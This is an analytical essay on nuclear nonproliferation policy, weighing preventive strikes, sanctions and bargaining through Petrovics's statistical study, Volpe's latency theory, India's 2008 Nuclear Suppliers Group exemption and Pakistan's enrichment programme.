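Much of the appeal of bombing a nuclear plant is that its owner doesn't have to believe or promise anything. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor France had supplied to Iraq, because Israel feared it would be used to make plutonium for bombs.

Supporters of preventive strikes count this raid as a success. Iraq had bought the reactor whole and could not build another by itself. It still had no bomb ten years later, when its defeat in the Gulf War let inspectors in. *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics's statistical study of policies towards countries seeking the bomb, notes that supporters also cite Israel's 2007 attack on a reactor in Syria. In their view, both raids show that force can override a government that will not negotiate.

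Critics argue that Israel replaced a visible danger with a hidden one. Drawing on *Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 article by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Petrovics reports that Iraq responded by redoubling its effort and turning to secret uranium enrichment.

However, a bigger programme is not necessarily faster, and Iraq's did not produce a weapon in the ten years it had. The raid was also not Iraq's only reason to want one. When Israel attacked, Iraq was in the early stages of an eight-year war with Iran, which it had invaded in 1980. The raid's effect depends largely on what Saddam Hussein intended beforehand. It probably delayed him if he had already decided to build a bomb, but it may have helped persuade him to build one if he had not.

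Whoever is right about Iraq, Osirak makes strikes look more effective than they would be against a country that can build its own plants. The reactor was a single large target that Iraq had imported and could not replace. A government that makes centrifuges at home keeps its engineers, its designs and probably some of its workshops after an attack. The attacker must then be ready to strike again or get the government to agree not to rebuild.

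### Capability as something to trade

Volpe, a political scientist, asks why countries that can make the explosive material for a nuclear weapon wait years without building one, even though a half-finished programme invites sanctions and attack. Some do not want to leave the Nonproliferation Treaty or lose an ally's protection. Some want fuel for reactors, some are undecided, and some are enlarging their plants so they can later build many bombs quickly. Volpe adds that some wait because they can use the unfinished programme to bargain.

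He finds examples among friends and enemies of the United States. In the 1960s, Italy hinted that it might build a bomb to get more military assistance, and Japan did the same to recover Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War. Libya traded its enrichment equipment for sanctions relief in 2003. In a 1975 study, the Central Intelligence Agency had predicted that such bargaining would become more common.

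The United States has reason to give something up to keep both enemies and allies from getting nuclear weapons. An enemy with even a few bombs is much harder to intimidate. An ally with bombs may draw the United States into a war or restrict what Washington can do in a crisis.

How much a country can get in a bargain depends on its latency, its technical ability to build a bomb. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) describes a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. A country with only a research reactor and some drawings is many years from being able to carry out a threat to build a bomb, so other countries can wait or try to block its purchases. The threat becomes serious once the country can enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

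After that, the country has trouble convincing others that it will keep a promise to stop. Other governments will make concessions in return for restraint only if they expect it to last, and a large enrichment plant shortens the breakout time, the estimated time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. If the breakout time is a year, other governments have months to react to cheating, but if it is two weeks, they may learn of it too late. To be believed, the country must therefore offer more, such as removing machines or admitting more inspectors, and it gives up more by doing so as the programme grows. Mature programmes are also harder to reverse. Volpe concludes that a country's bargaining position is best when it first acquires enrichment or reprocessing, and declines afterwards.

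An advanced country can still reach an agreement, but it has to give up a lot at the start for a modest reward. Volpe mentions limits on breakout capacity, third-party mediation and confidence-building measures as ways to make its promise believable. Domestic politics can also help. In Japan, governing coalitions came to depend on keeping the country non-nuclear, which gave Washington stronger evidence of its intentions than a diplomatic note could have.

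In return for an ally's restraint, Volpe thinks the United States should be ready to provide benefits and then keep its promise of protection for as long as it wants the restraint to last. With an adversary, it should seek technical limits and political commitments together, combine rewards with penalties, and keep delivering the rewards for as long as the agreement lasts. If it stops, the other government has an excuse to stop keeping its own commitments.

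Volpe's theory explains why a small enrichment programme can give a government more bargaining power than a large one. It also gives export controls a use even after they no longer constrain a country tightly. If they slow the growth of an enrichment plant, they leave more time to make a deal while a promise not to build a bomb is still easy to make. But his detailed evidence comes from Japan, North Korea and Iran, which he chose because they bargained, so it is of little use for estimating how many governments reached the same technical stage and had no interest in a deal. A bargain may also reward a government for giving up nothing. A government that never meant to build a bomb has a strong incentive to pretend that it might, and the country offering concessions will find it hard to tell.

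### A limit in exchange, or membership for good conduct

People often use the word "bargain" for two different arrangements. One is an exchange, in which a country accepts a specific limit, such as a cap on enrichment or the closure of a plant, in return for a specific benefit. Inspectors can check the limit, and either side can suspend its part if the other cheats. Libya's 2003 agreement was an exchange.

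With admission, by contrast, the members of a group give a country access to trade, technology or decision-making because it has behaved responsibly (by keeping a clean record on exports, for example) and they expect it to go on doing so. The country does not have to shut down or cap anything it has built. Admission is also harder to take back, particularly in a group that decides by consensus, where the new member gains a vote on the group's later decisions.

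An exchange has worked if the country produces less than it otherwise would have, or stops at a level it could have passed. A country admitted to a club, by contrast, may keep enlarging its arsenal without breaking any promise, and the members may still be satisfied because they wanted it to control its exports or become a partner. If it controls its exports after joining, that does not prove it would have agreed to limit its weapons in exchange for something.

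The NPT has elements of both: members give up the bomb, and all who do so get access to civilian nuclear trade. Rewarding a country for halting a weapons programme might encourage others to start one, but Petrovics, in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, sees an advantage in offering the same benefits to all members. Any country that keeps to the treaty can receive nuclear cooperation and diplomatic recognition, which Petrovics rates as the most effective inducements, so a government gains nothing extra by threatening to build a bomb first. However, these inducements will not satisfy a country that wants a special concession, such as a guarantee against attack, because every compliant member already gets them.

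### What happened after each policy

Petrovics tried to compare penalties and inducements directly, using data from 1945 to 2012. Each observation is one country in one year, and the main tests cover only countries with an active weapons programme. Petrovics combined 14 existing datasets to record which of ten policies a country faced, then looked at whether its enrichment and reprocessing plants grew or shrank the following year. The measure is based on the number of plants and whether each is laboratory, pilot or commercial scale.

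Plants grew in about 15 percent of the country-years and shrank in about 8 percent. The table shows how often growth and shrinkage followed, with and without a given policy.

| Policy in a given year | Reversal next year: without → with the policy | Acceleration next year: without → with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions over the nuclear programme | 9% → 6% | 14% → 16% |
| Explicit threat of force | 8% → 8% | 14% → 23% |
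| Military dispute | 6% → 9% | 10% → 16% |
| Reduced diplomatic ties | 6% → 11% | 16% → 13% |
| Increased diplomatic ties | 7% → 13% | 15% → 15% |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 5% → 12% | 14% → 15% |
| Limited defence agreement, such as a pledge not to attack | 6% → 14% | 15% → 14% |
| Foreign aid | 9% → 6% | 16% → 13% |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best and that coercion often backfires, because a threatened government feels a greater need for nuclear weapons. One-off payments such as aid do not reassure it, and withdrawing diplomats shows disapproval but does not frighten it.

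The statistical model, which controls for the other policies and the time period, gives more mixed results. Nuclear cooperation agreements raise the odds of reversal about 1.8 times, with no clear effect on acceleration. Military disputes raise the odds of acceleration about 1.9 times, but they also raise the odds of reversal about 2.8 times, more than cooperation does. Sanctions over the nuclear programme have no detectable effect on either outcome. The model therefore supports the case for cooperation more strongly than the claim that sanctions make matters worse.

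Some of the categories are also much broader than their names suggest. Military disputes appear in 706 of 954 country-years, so most are ordinary clashes rather than raids on nuclear plants. The data could hardly settle the Osirak debate, because Osirak was a reactor and the data cover enrichment and reprocessing plants. Petrovics writes that Syria redoubled its effort after the 2007 attack, but the paper's country table records no growth there. Explicit threats of force cover only 26 country-years, so the 23 percent in the table is six of them.

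Another problem is that governments tend to sign nuclear trade agreements with countries they already trust and to sanction those that have refused everything else. Petrovics measures the outcome a year after the policy so that the outcome cannot have caused the policy, but the same hostility could still have caused both the sanctions and the new centrifuges. When Petrovics uses a common remedy in an appendix, comparing each country only with itself at other times, nearly all the effects disappear, including that of nuclear cooperation. Petrovics attributes this to having too few events per country. That may be right, but it would mean the data are too thin to support a strong conclusion.

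The estimates also differ considerably between versions of the work. In Petrovics's earlier slides, which use a different model, nuclear sanctions raise the odds of acceleration 3.7 times, and nuclear cooperation raises the odds of both acceleration and reversal. In the same slides, nuclear cooperation with a rival has a far larger estimated effect on reversal than cooperation with an ally, presumably because a friendly gesture from an enemy reduces fear more.

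None of this contradicts Miller. Petrovics's main tests exclude countries that never started a programme, which are the ones on which Miller thinks sanctions work. Miller too expects sanctions to do little against most governments that have started one. Petrovics also acknowledges that one year is a short time to judge a policy meant to wear a government down.

### Where the two views predict different outcomes

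If penalties are what restrains capable countries, those with the most to lose should be the ones that hold back. A country that gets little trade and no aid from the West should press ahead unless a broad coalition can hurt it by other means. If bargaining matters more, even an isolated and hostile country should accept limits when it gets a good enough offer.

Miller thinks the best time to act is before the programme begins, while the government is still weighing what it could lose. Volpe thinks it is later, when the first enrichment or reprocessing plant starts operating, because until then the country has little to offer in a bargain.

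Changes in policy are a better test of the two views. When sanctions tighten and nobody offers relief, Miller would expect a government to give in if the sanctions do more damage than it had foreseen. Volpe and Petrovics would expect it to continue, and perhaps to build faster to have more to trade or to feel safer. When the benefits of a deal end but the threat of sanctions remains, a government should restart its program if it had stopped in return for those benefits, but not if it had stopped out of fear.

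An agreement with one country can also influence other governments. If rewards encourage imitation, as supporters of penalties fear, other governments should begin building plants after they see a country paid to stop. If the main danger is broken promises, they should be more likely to build plants after they see a country disarm and then suffer for it.

Most cases mix sanctions with offers, so the final result seldom shows which view is right. The order of events is more useful because it can show whether a government accepted a limit when the pressure rose or only once the offer improved.

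## Did the embargo still hurt India, and did exempting it buy restraint?

The main nuclear exporters sold India very little for 34 years, then lifted most of that embargo in one decision in September 2008. By then India could already design and build its own reactors. If its nuclear output rose sharply once trade resumed, the embargo had still been holding India back. The exporters also secured some restraint if India accepted limits that it would otherwise have refused.

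### What India built after 1974

Canada supplied the research reactor in which India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion, and the United States supplied the heavy water. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, lets a reactor run on natural uranium without enrichment. India called the explosion peaceful. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, writes that India's agreement with Canada may have permitted a peaceful explosion. But in 1970 the US State Department had told its embassy in India that it would regard any such explosion as weapons development.

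Canada froze nuclear ties in 1974 and formally ended them in 1976, according to Electricity Forum's *Canada ends 3--year ban on atomic co-operation with India*. Its engineers left a power plant in Rajasthan with one reactor barely finished and a second incomplete. India got the second running in 1980 and based its own reactors on the design. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, considers the reactors at Madras, from the mid-1980s, and at Narora, from the early 1990s, largely Indian-made.

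The design suited India's limited heavy industry. It holds the fuel in pressure tubes, so India did not have to forge one large steel vessel, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. The design also suited India's wish to keep the option of a bomb. Tellis points out that these reactors produce plutonium usable in weapons and needed no imported enriched fuel, so India could keep some of them free of safeguards.

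India opened six heavy-water plants between 1977 and 1991 and, after early shortages, eventually produced more heavy water than its reactors needed. It also learned to enrich uranium in its own centrifuges and to reprocess used fuel, although foreigners had helped with its first reprocessing plant, at Trombay.

The embargo was never complete. France, China and later Russia sold fuel for two safeguarded American-built reactors at Tarapur. Until 1992 the NSG allowed sales to India if the item itself was under safeguards. In 1988 the Soviet Union agreed to supply India with two 1,000-megawatt reactors.

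### The cost in time and reactor size

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear programme, predicted in 1954 that the country would have 8,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980. In 2024 it had 7,425. Indian officials usually blame the embargo. Tellis finds much truth in that, but also lists causes unrelated to foreign suppliers, such as expensive land, local opposition, costly borrowing, frequent design changes, and component makers with too few orders to become efficient.

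The embargo's early effect is clearest in the performance of India's reactors. A reactor's capacity factor is its actual output over a period as a share of what it would produce at full power. Until the mid-1990s, India's capacity factors were among the lowest in the world, which the World Nuclear Association attributes to the technical difficulties of isolation. They rose from 60 percent in 1995 to 85 percent in 2001–02 while the embargo was still in force, apparently because Indian engineers had learned to manage without foreign help.

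Isolation also kept India's reactors small. The reactors India built itself were no larger than 220 megawatts until 2005, when it started its first 540-megawatt one. It started a 700-megawatt reactor in 2020. Foreign companies routinely build reactors of 1,000 megawatts or more, and Tellis thinks larger reactors would make Indian nuclear power cheaper.

India built reactors more slowly after the embargo ended in 2008, which suggests that the embargo was no longer holding construction back. During the embargo, India started up its first 540-megawatt reactor after five years of construction, seven months ahead of schedule. It planned to have its first four 700-megawatt reactors running by 2017, but it connected the first three to the grid in 2021, 2024 and 2025 and has yet to connect the fourth. The reasons the World Nuclear Association cites for the delays are late deliveries from Indian factories,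 tight finances and a 2010 law that exposed equipment suppliers to claims after an accident. The law also kept American and French companies from building any of the reactors they had discussed with India.

Lifting the ban on reactor sales has therefore changed little so far. But the ban may have hurt India in 1980, when the country had far less experience and might have bought dozens of large reactors.

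### Why a country that could build reactors ran short of uranium

Fuel was a different matter. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit on Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008) gives these figures for the country's heavy-water reactors:

| Financial year | Capacity at year's end (megawatts) | Capacity factor | Electricity (billion kilowatt-hours) |
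|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 2,400 | 80% | 16.8 |
| 2003–04 | 2,450 | 72% | 15.3 |
| 2004–05 | 2,450 | 67% | 14.4 |
| 2005–06 | 3,040 | 64% | 15.5 |
| 2006–07 | 3,580 | 54% | 16.0 |
| 2007–08 | 3,580 | 50% | 14.4 |

India's reactors produced less electricity even after the country added almost 1,200 megawatts of capacity. The auditors estimated the loss over five years at 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours, worth about 60 billion rupees.

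India did have ore, and the auditors reported that it could economically mine 71,159 tonnes of uranium. Their planning figures implied that the reactors operating in 2007 would need roughly half of that over a 40-year life. But a newly explored deposit takes 10 to 15 years to yield fuel, and India had let its mining fall behind.

The Department of Atomic Energy, which runs the programme, told the auditors that the problem began around 1990, when its reactors were opening late and running poorly, so uranium piled up. Government auditors criticised the cost of holding the stock, and the department said this contributed to the closing of new mine projects. Then the reactors improved and used up the surplus. In August 2000 a departmental committee warned of a shortage from 2003–04, but the department still sought approval for four more reactors, partly to keep its engineers and manufacturers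 in practice.

Meanwhile, disputes over land, environmental permits and local resistance held up the three best new deposits. The mills that turn ore into uranium concentrate could not keep up with the existing mines, and in March 2007 more than 93,000 tonnes of ore were waiting to be processed. The auditors called this mismatch avoidable.

Most countries with such a shortfall would have bought uranium abroad, but India could not because it refused the full-scope safeguards that the NSG had required since 1992. PNNL's *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (2007), a report from a US government laboratory, cites both the import ban and slow Indian mining as causes. Poor planning created the shortage, and the embargo kept India from correcting it quickly. Export controls can therefore still constrain a country through its need for a cheap raw material, long after it has mastered the advanced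 machinery.

### What happened when imports resumed

In December 2008 India signed its first uranium contract since the exemption, with the French company Areva, and in February 2009 it signed others with Russia's TVEL (Department of Atomic Energy, 2024). It could use the imported uranium only in reactors under safeguards. So for several years the same state company ran some reactors on imported fuel and others on Indian fuel, and the two groups can be compared directly.

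Pioneer's *NPCIL breaks own generation record* (2012) reports that the nine reactors on imported fuel had an average capacity factor of 97 percent in 2011–12. The other ten ran on Indian uranium. Their capacity factors, given in the Lok Sabha's *Capacity of Atomic Plants* (2012), a minister's answer to the lower house of parliament, range from 48 to 91 percent, with a size-weighted average of 67 percent. The minister said they ran at reduced power to match the fuel supply.

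A 30-point gap is good evidence that the ban on uranium sales had still been constraining India. Several of the nine reactors were new or recently refurbished, which probably widened the gap somewhat.

Imported uranium explains only part of the improvement in India's reactors after 2008. Average output across all reactors rose from 50 percent of capacity in 2008–09 to 61 percent in 2009–10, and the government told the Lok Sabha that both imports and additional Indian uranium were responsible. Business Standard's *India's nuclear plants improve power generation* reports that twelve heavy-water reactors went from 40 to 70 percent because of two Indian mills. By 2017 even the reactors that depended on Indian fuel were running close to full power.

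Still, India has come to rely on imported uranium. It bought 18,843 tonnes between 2008–09 and 2024–25, according to Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. Electricity from imported fuel grew from 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 to 39.2 billion in 2024–25, when it made up most of India's nuclear output.

### From the 1998 tests to the exemption

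India carried out five nuclear tests in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-armed state. American law already prescribed penalties for a test, so the Indian government had a fair idea of what would follow. The United States stopped most aid and arms sales to India and opposed loans to it from international lenders. Within months Congress let the president waive many of these measures, and President George W. Bush lifted the rest in September 2001.

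The sanctions did little harm to the nuclear programme itself, which had long since lost most of its foreign suppliers. According to the Delhi Policy Group's *India's Evolving Nuclear Energy Landscape*, India had ten working reactors and six under construction when it tested, had enough expertise to continue, and lacked only uranium.

Bush's advisers began planning nuclear cooperation with India before he took office, Hibbs writes, because they saw it as a counterweight to China. The two governments announced their plan in July 2005. On the Indian side, Shreyans Kumar Jain, the head of the state reactor company, calls for a quick agreement in India Environment Portal's *SOS on uranium fuel supply* because "we need uranium very badly".

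The United States still had to persuade the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September 2008. *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), the text of the exemption, begins with steps India had "voluntarily taken". The table lists these steps beside what India has not accepted.

| Subject | What India undertook | What it did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | To continue its own moratorium | A binding ban on tests |
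| Inspections | To separate civil from military plants and place the civil ones under safeguards | Full-scope safeguards or membership of the NPT |
| Material for weapons | To work towards a treaty ending its production | A halt before such a treaty exists |
| Exports | To follow the NSG's guidelines and withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries without it | Accepted without a comparable exception |

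In return, NSG members may sell India reactors, fuel and dual-use goods for civil plants under safeguards. The group's special restrictions on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology still apply. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) notes that the waiver does not mention what would happen after another Indian nuclear test. A member can call for consultations, but Hibbs points out that revoking the exemption would take a consensus.

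Most of these commitments described what India was already doing. It had stopped testing in 1998, and its government had long prided itself on not passing on nuclear technology. Sood (2018), in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes*, dates India's turn towards export controls to the early 1990s, after Indian chemicals with military uses had reached Iran and Iraq.

India's main new concession was to accept safeguards inspections at eight more power reactors, in addition to six that were already covered or would have been anyway. It put the eight under safeguards over the following years, but it decided for itself which plants were civil. The exemption was more a reward for good conduct than an exchange for new restraint.

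### Has the exemption kept India from testing?

India began its moratorium on nuclear tests ten years before the exporters exempted it from the embargo, so the exemption cannot have caused the moratorium. Pakistan, which has no exemption, has not tested since May 1998 either.

Trade may have given India more to lose from another nuclear test, because suppliers could stop selling fuel. But nuclear power provides only about 3 percent of India's electricity, including about 2 percent from imported uranium. Tellis adds that India keeps fuel reserves and could buy from other sellers, including some outside the NSG. He also doubts that Washington would cut off supplies, because it now sees India's weapons as useful against China.

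There is better evidence that the threat of penalties worked, though only for a while. According to *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Parekh, 2026), American satellites detected preparations for a test in 1995, and Prime Minister P.V. Narasimha Rao called it off under pressure from President Bill Clinton. Another Indian government went ahead with testing in 1998.

### Did imported fuel free Indian uranium for weapons?

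Before 2008 India's heavy-water power reactors and its weapons programme depended on uranium from the same Indian mines. Importing uranium for the reactors would leave more of India's own for weapons, so some saw the exemption as indirect help with the bomb.

Imports did free some Indian uranium. Four 220-megawatt reactors, two in Rajasthan and two at Kakrapar, ran on Indian fuel until they came under safeguards in 2010–11 and could switch to imported fuel. The auditors' planning figure was 101,600 tonnes of uranium for 10,000 megawatts over 40 years, which implies that those four reactors would need about 220 tonnes a year.

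Much of the uranium that imports freed probably went into electricity. The reactors still on Indian fuel had a weighted average capacity factor of about 55 percent in 2009–10, before the switch, and 67 percent two years later. In 2023 the government said that domestic mines were adequately supplying the reactors outside international safeguards (Department of Atomic Energy 2023). If the weapons programme had taken all the freed uranium, those reactors could have recovered only through new mining.

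However, a weapons programme needs much less uranium than a fleet of power reactors, so India could have diverted a modest amount without visibly reducing electricity output. For the same reason, the shortage may never have held back the weapons programme. Even in 2008, the government could have supplied it first and let the power stations run at half capacity. India does not publish how it divides its ore, so outsiders cannot tell whether uranium was diverted or whether the shortage limited the weapons programme.

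The exemption certainly made it easier for India to produce both nuclear power and plutonium, because power stations no longer have to go short of fuel if the government wants more plutonium. India also kept the means of producing plutonium. Eight power reactors were still outside safeguards in 2017. In April 2026 India started up a 500-megawatt breeder, a type of reactor that can produce more plutonium than it consumes, and it is also closed to international inspectors.

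### Pakistan's reactors and the weakening of the rule

Critics expected that exempting India from the 1992 safeguards rule would encourage other suppliers to make their own exceptions. China's reactor sales to Pakistan began before India's exemption, though they seem to fit this prediction. China agreed to build its first power reactor there before the 1992 rule and joined the NSG only in 2004. It has kept selling reactors to Pakistan since, including two of about 1,100 megawatts each near Karachi that began operating in 2021 and 2022. Hibbs writes that many members object and that China always answers that it concluded the supply agreements before 1992. China would probably have made the same argument without the Indian exemption, but the United States had less standing to object after pressing the group to waive the rule for its own partner.

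Russia's behaviour more clearly hints that the rule weakened. In late 2004 Russia refused to sell more fuel for the Tarapur reactors, in deference to the NSG. In March 2006 it agreed to resume sales, eight months after Washington announced its plan for India and more than two years before the group approved that plan. Russia had justified earlier deliveries on safety grounds, so the American announcement may not have been its only reason.

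The damage has been limited. No other country has obtained a similar exemption, and none has left the NPT over India's. But many treaty members resent it. Hibbs (2016), in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy*, reports that non-nuclear states objected to the exemption at the treaty's review conferences in 2010 and 2015, where they had reason to ask what they had gained by giving up the bomb.

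India and Pakistan both applied to join the NSG in 2016, and whichever entered first could veto the other. India wants the members to judge it on its own record. China insists on common criteria for all countries outside the NPT, which would give Pakistan a chance as well. Rafael Grossi, then an Argentine diplomat and now head of the IAEA, drafted criteria meant to work for both, but one government objected to the procedure and others thought the criteria favoured India.

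Besides China, other governments have resisted India's application over its absence from the NPT, and Parekh lists Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland among them. Some countries that support India in public are less keen in private. An official from one NSG member told Hibbs that "India has been difficult" in the other export control groups it has joined. The application was still stuck in January 2026.

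The exemption makes the deadlock easier for India to tolerate, because India can already buy reactors and fuel, and a single friendly government can stop the group from revoking that right. Some participants in a 2015 workshop that Hibbs describes wanted to offer India membership in return for specific concessions, but by then the group had little left to offer except prestige and a vote.

### The arguments in 2008 and the position in 2026

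*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008) welcomed the end of India's isolation as recognition of its clean export record and a boost to its economy. Other defenders of the exemption argued that India already had nuclear weapons, so the embargo was hurting its power stations without disarming it. They could also argue that the old exporters were losing their monopoly, so it made sense to get a country as capable as India to follow the rules. One NSG member estimated in 2011 that 110 countries could supply the dual-use goods on the group's list, more than half of them outside the group.

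The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision to exempt India "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) said that it violated the NPT and that Washington had strong-armed six reluctant governments. The claim that it violated the NPT is weak, because the treaty requires safeguards on what exporters supply and the exemption keeps those safeguards. The critics' objection to the terms is stronger, because the suppliers gave up their main condition for trade, largely for strategic reasons, and got no limit on India's arsenal.

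The exemption has not set off the rush of new nuclear states that its critics expected, or the nuclear boom in India that its supporters expected. In 2009 the state reactor company was aiming for 60,000 megawatts by 2032. News Arena's *India's nuclear growth faces uranium crunch* (2026) puts its capacity in August 2026 at 8,780 megawatts.

Foreign reactor sales may yet pick up, since India replaced its liability law in December 2025 and opened the industry to private companies. Fuel is easier to get. The Tribune's *India, Canada ink $2.6 bn uranium supply pact* reports that Canada, which cut India off in the 1970s, has signed a $2.6 billion deal to supply it with uranium. India will need the imports, because a parliamentary committee found in August 2026 that the country's mines produce only about 30 percent of the uranium its planned heavy-water reactors would use.

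### What the case says about the four views

India's uranium shortage supports the view that export controls still cause delay after a country can make the equipment itself, but the delay was in producing electricity. India built and tested nuclear weapons under the embargo, and the shortage did not visibly slow the growth of its arsenal.

From 1992 to 2008 India could have bought all the uranium it wanted by opening its nuclear plants to inspectors and giving up the bomb. It chose instead to let reactors stand half idle. Sood traces its determination to a lost war with China in 1962, China's first nuclear test two years later, and the arrival of an American aircraft carrier in the Bay of Bengal during the 1971 war with Pakistan. Suppliers could do little about those reasons, and cheaper electricity did not outweigh them.

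Penalties had less effect. The threat of them helped to postpone a test in 1995 but did not prevent the 1998 tests, and the penalties imposed afterwards did not last long.

The exemption brought inspectors into more reactors and committed India in writing to export rules it had once denounced. But India kept its freedom to produce plutonium and build bombs, so the deal is poor evidence that trade can restrain a weapons programme. It is also poor evidence that such a bargain must fail, because the suppliers did not hold out for a cap on India's arsenal, even though its reactors were running at half power for lack of fuel. Nobody found out what limits India would have accepted in exchange for uranium if they had.

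## Does a denied buyer become a seller? Pakistan

Pakistan built its bomb with centrifuge designs taken from Europe, parts bought piece by piece and help from China. By the late 1980s it could make weapons-grade uranium, and Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who had brought home the designs, was offering the same technology to other countries. Supplier denial relies on the few countries able to make an item agreeing not to sell it, so a former buyer that starts selling can undo the others' agreement.

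### From stolen designs to home-made centrifuges

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's president, secretly decided in 1972 to seek nuclear weapons, after his country lost a war to India. The next year he opened talks to buy a reprocessing plant from France. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), American intelligence analysts assumed until 1978 that a Pakistani bomb would use plutonium and gave little thought to enrichment.

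Khan was working in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, and in 1974 he got access to the company's classified designs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Urenco's Dutch partner was rushing to set up a German-designed machine and let Khan see a lot of data on it. He left for Pakistan in 1975. Export controls could not have stopped him, because nobody had applied to export anything. The Dutch tightened security afterwards, but the Germans did not learn from the Dutch experience, and engineers from a German firm later gave Urenco designs to Iraq.

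The designs were of little use without parts, many of which were on no control list. When Britain at last restricted inverters in late 1978, it warned other suppliers of a "potentially serious loophole" and asked them to do the same, according to cables that the National Security Archive (2011) obtained. West German officials replied that their controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought a lot there. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (1978), British officials accept that Pakistan already has the technology to make inverters and that delay may be the best outcome.

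Over the next three years the United States sent about 300 demarches, or formal diplomatic requests, asking other governments to stop particular sales. Williamson (1981), in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, a memo from the US arms control agency, writes that one aim was "to force the Pakistanis to manufacture items themselves", which would tie up their few skilled engineers and managers. Washington therefore deliberately pushed Pakistan towards domestic production, hoping it would be slow.

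Williamson estimated that the campaign had delayed enrichment by about two years. France had stopped 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge parts in one order, and Switzerland had seized the first 500 rotors of an order for about 6,500. Export controls had not seriously hindered work in other areas, such as converting uranium into gas for the centrifuges. The agency was assessing its own campaign, so two years may be an overestimate, but losing orders of that size must have hurt a programme that could not yet make the parts.

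Export control lists caught up slowly. In 1987 they covered finished tubes of a special steel used in centrifuges, but bars of the same steel needed a licence only if the exporter had reason to know they were for enrichment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its dual-use list and catch-all rule long after Pakistan had a working enrichment plant.

China then belonged to neither the NPT nor the NSG, so better export control lists would not have stopped it. The National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) cites an account that Khan briefed Chinese nuclear officials in September 1976, when he was in Beijing for Mao Zedong's funeral. According to the account, Pakistan then helped China with its lagging enrichment programme and received uranium hexafluoride in return. If this is right, Pakistan was trading in Urenco's technology about a decade before Khan's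 sales to Iran.

By the early 1990s, Western intelligence agencies had concluded that Pakistan had built two German-designed types of centrifuge, but it kept seeking supplies abroad. US authorities arrested a buyer of centrifuge steel in 1987 and a dealer in restricted electronics in 2004. Export controls may have slowed the programme or made it more expensive, but they have not stopped it from growing. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen and Korda (2025) estimate that the country has about 170 warheads and could have around 200 by the late 2020s.

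### Why American penalties did not last

American law required penalties for much of what Pakistan was doing, and Washington imposed them three times. The table shows each decision alongside what the United States wanted from Pakistan at the time.

| Date | American decision | What Washington wanted from Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | Cuts off aid over the enrichment plant | Good relations, but nothing urgent |
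| 1981 | Waives that law for six years and plans $3.2 billion in aid | A supply route to Afghans fighting the Soviet army |
| 1987 | Keeps aid flowing after the centrifuge-steel arrest | The same route, with Afghan talks at a critical stage |
| October 1990 | Ends all military and most economic aid | Much less, since Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in 1989 |
| May 1998 | Imposes sweeping sanctions after nuclear tests, then eases them within months | A market for American wheat |
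| September 2001 | Lifts the remaining nuclear sanctions | Help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban |

The 1979 cut-off lasted less than a year in practice. On 26 December, as Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski wrote to President Jimmy Carter that "our security policy cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy". The sentence appears in the Congressional Research Service's 2005 report *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*. Carter offered Pakistan $400 million in aid, which its military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts".

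Ronald Reagan, Carter's successor, tried to replace the penalties with limits. Zia promised him not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent, the level used in reactor fuel. By 1987 American officials had information that Pakistan had passed 90 percent. When one of them raised this with Zia, he replied that Washington would have to accept his word. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the head of the US arms control agency wanted to cut off aid that summer. The State Department objected that a cutoff would weaken Reagan in talks with Moscow over Afghanistan, and the aid continued.

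Pakistan did keep one limit through these years, which was not to test a bomb. India's restraint explains this better than American aid does. Congress had made aid conditional on Pakistan not testing, but Pakistan held back for almost eight years after the aid stopped, and then tested in the same month as India.

In 1990 President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify, as a 1985 law required, that Pakistan had no nuclear device, so the United States withheld 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered. Pakistani commentators said that Washington was enforcing the law only because the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, a claim the US government denied. If Pakistan's leaders believed the commentators, they had little reason to think that giving up the programme would bring lasting relief from sanctions, which is another example of Pauly's assurance problem.

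Economic pressure might have worked better in 1998, because Pakistan was close to broke. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Sanction Waivers* (2001) puts the country's external debt at $32 billion and its debt payments at 60 percent of government revenue. But Congress exempted farm credits from sanctions in July 1998, two months after the tests, so that American growers could keep selling wheat there. Most aid stayed frozen until 2001 for other reasons, namely overdue debts and a 1999 military coup. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Washington rescheduled part of the debt and Congress allowed the president to waive the coup sanctions too.

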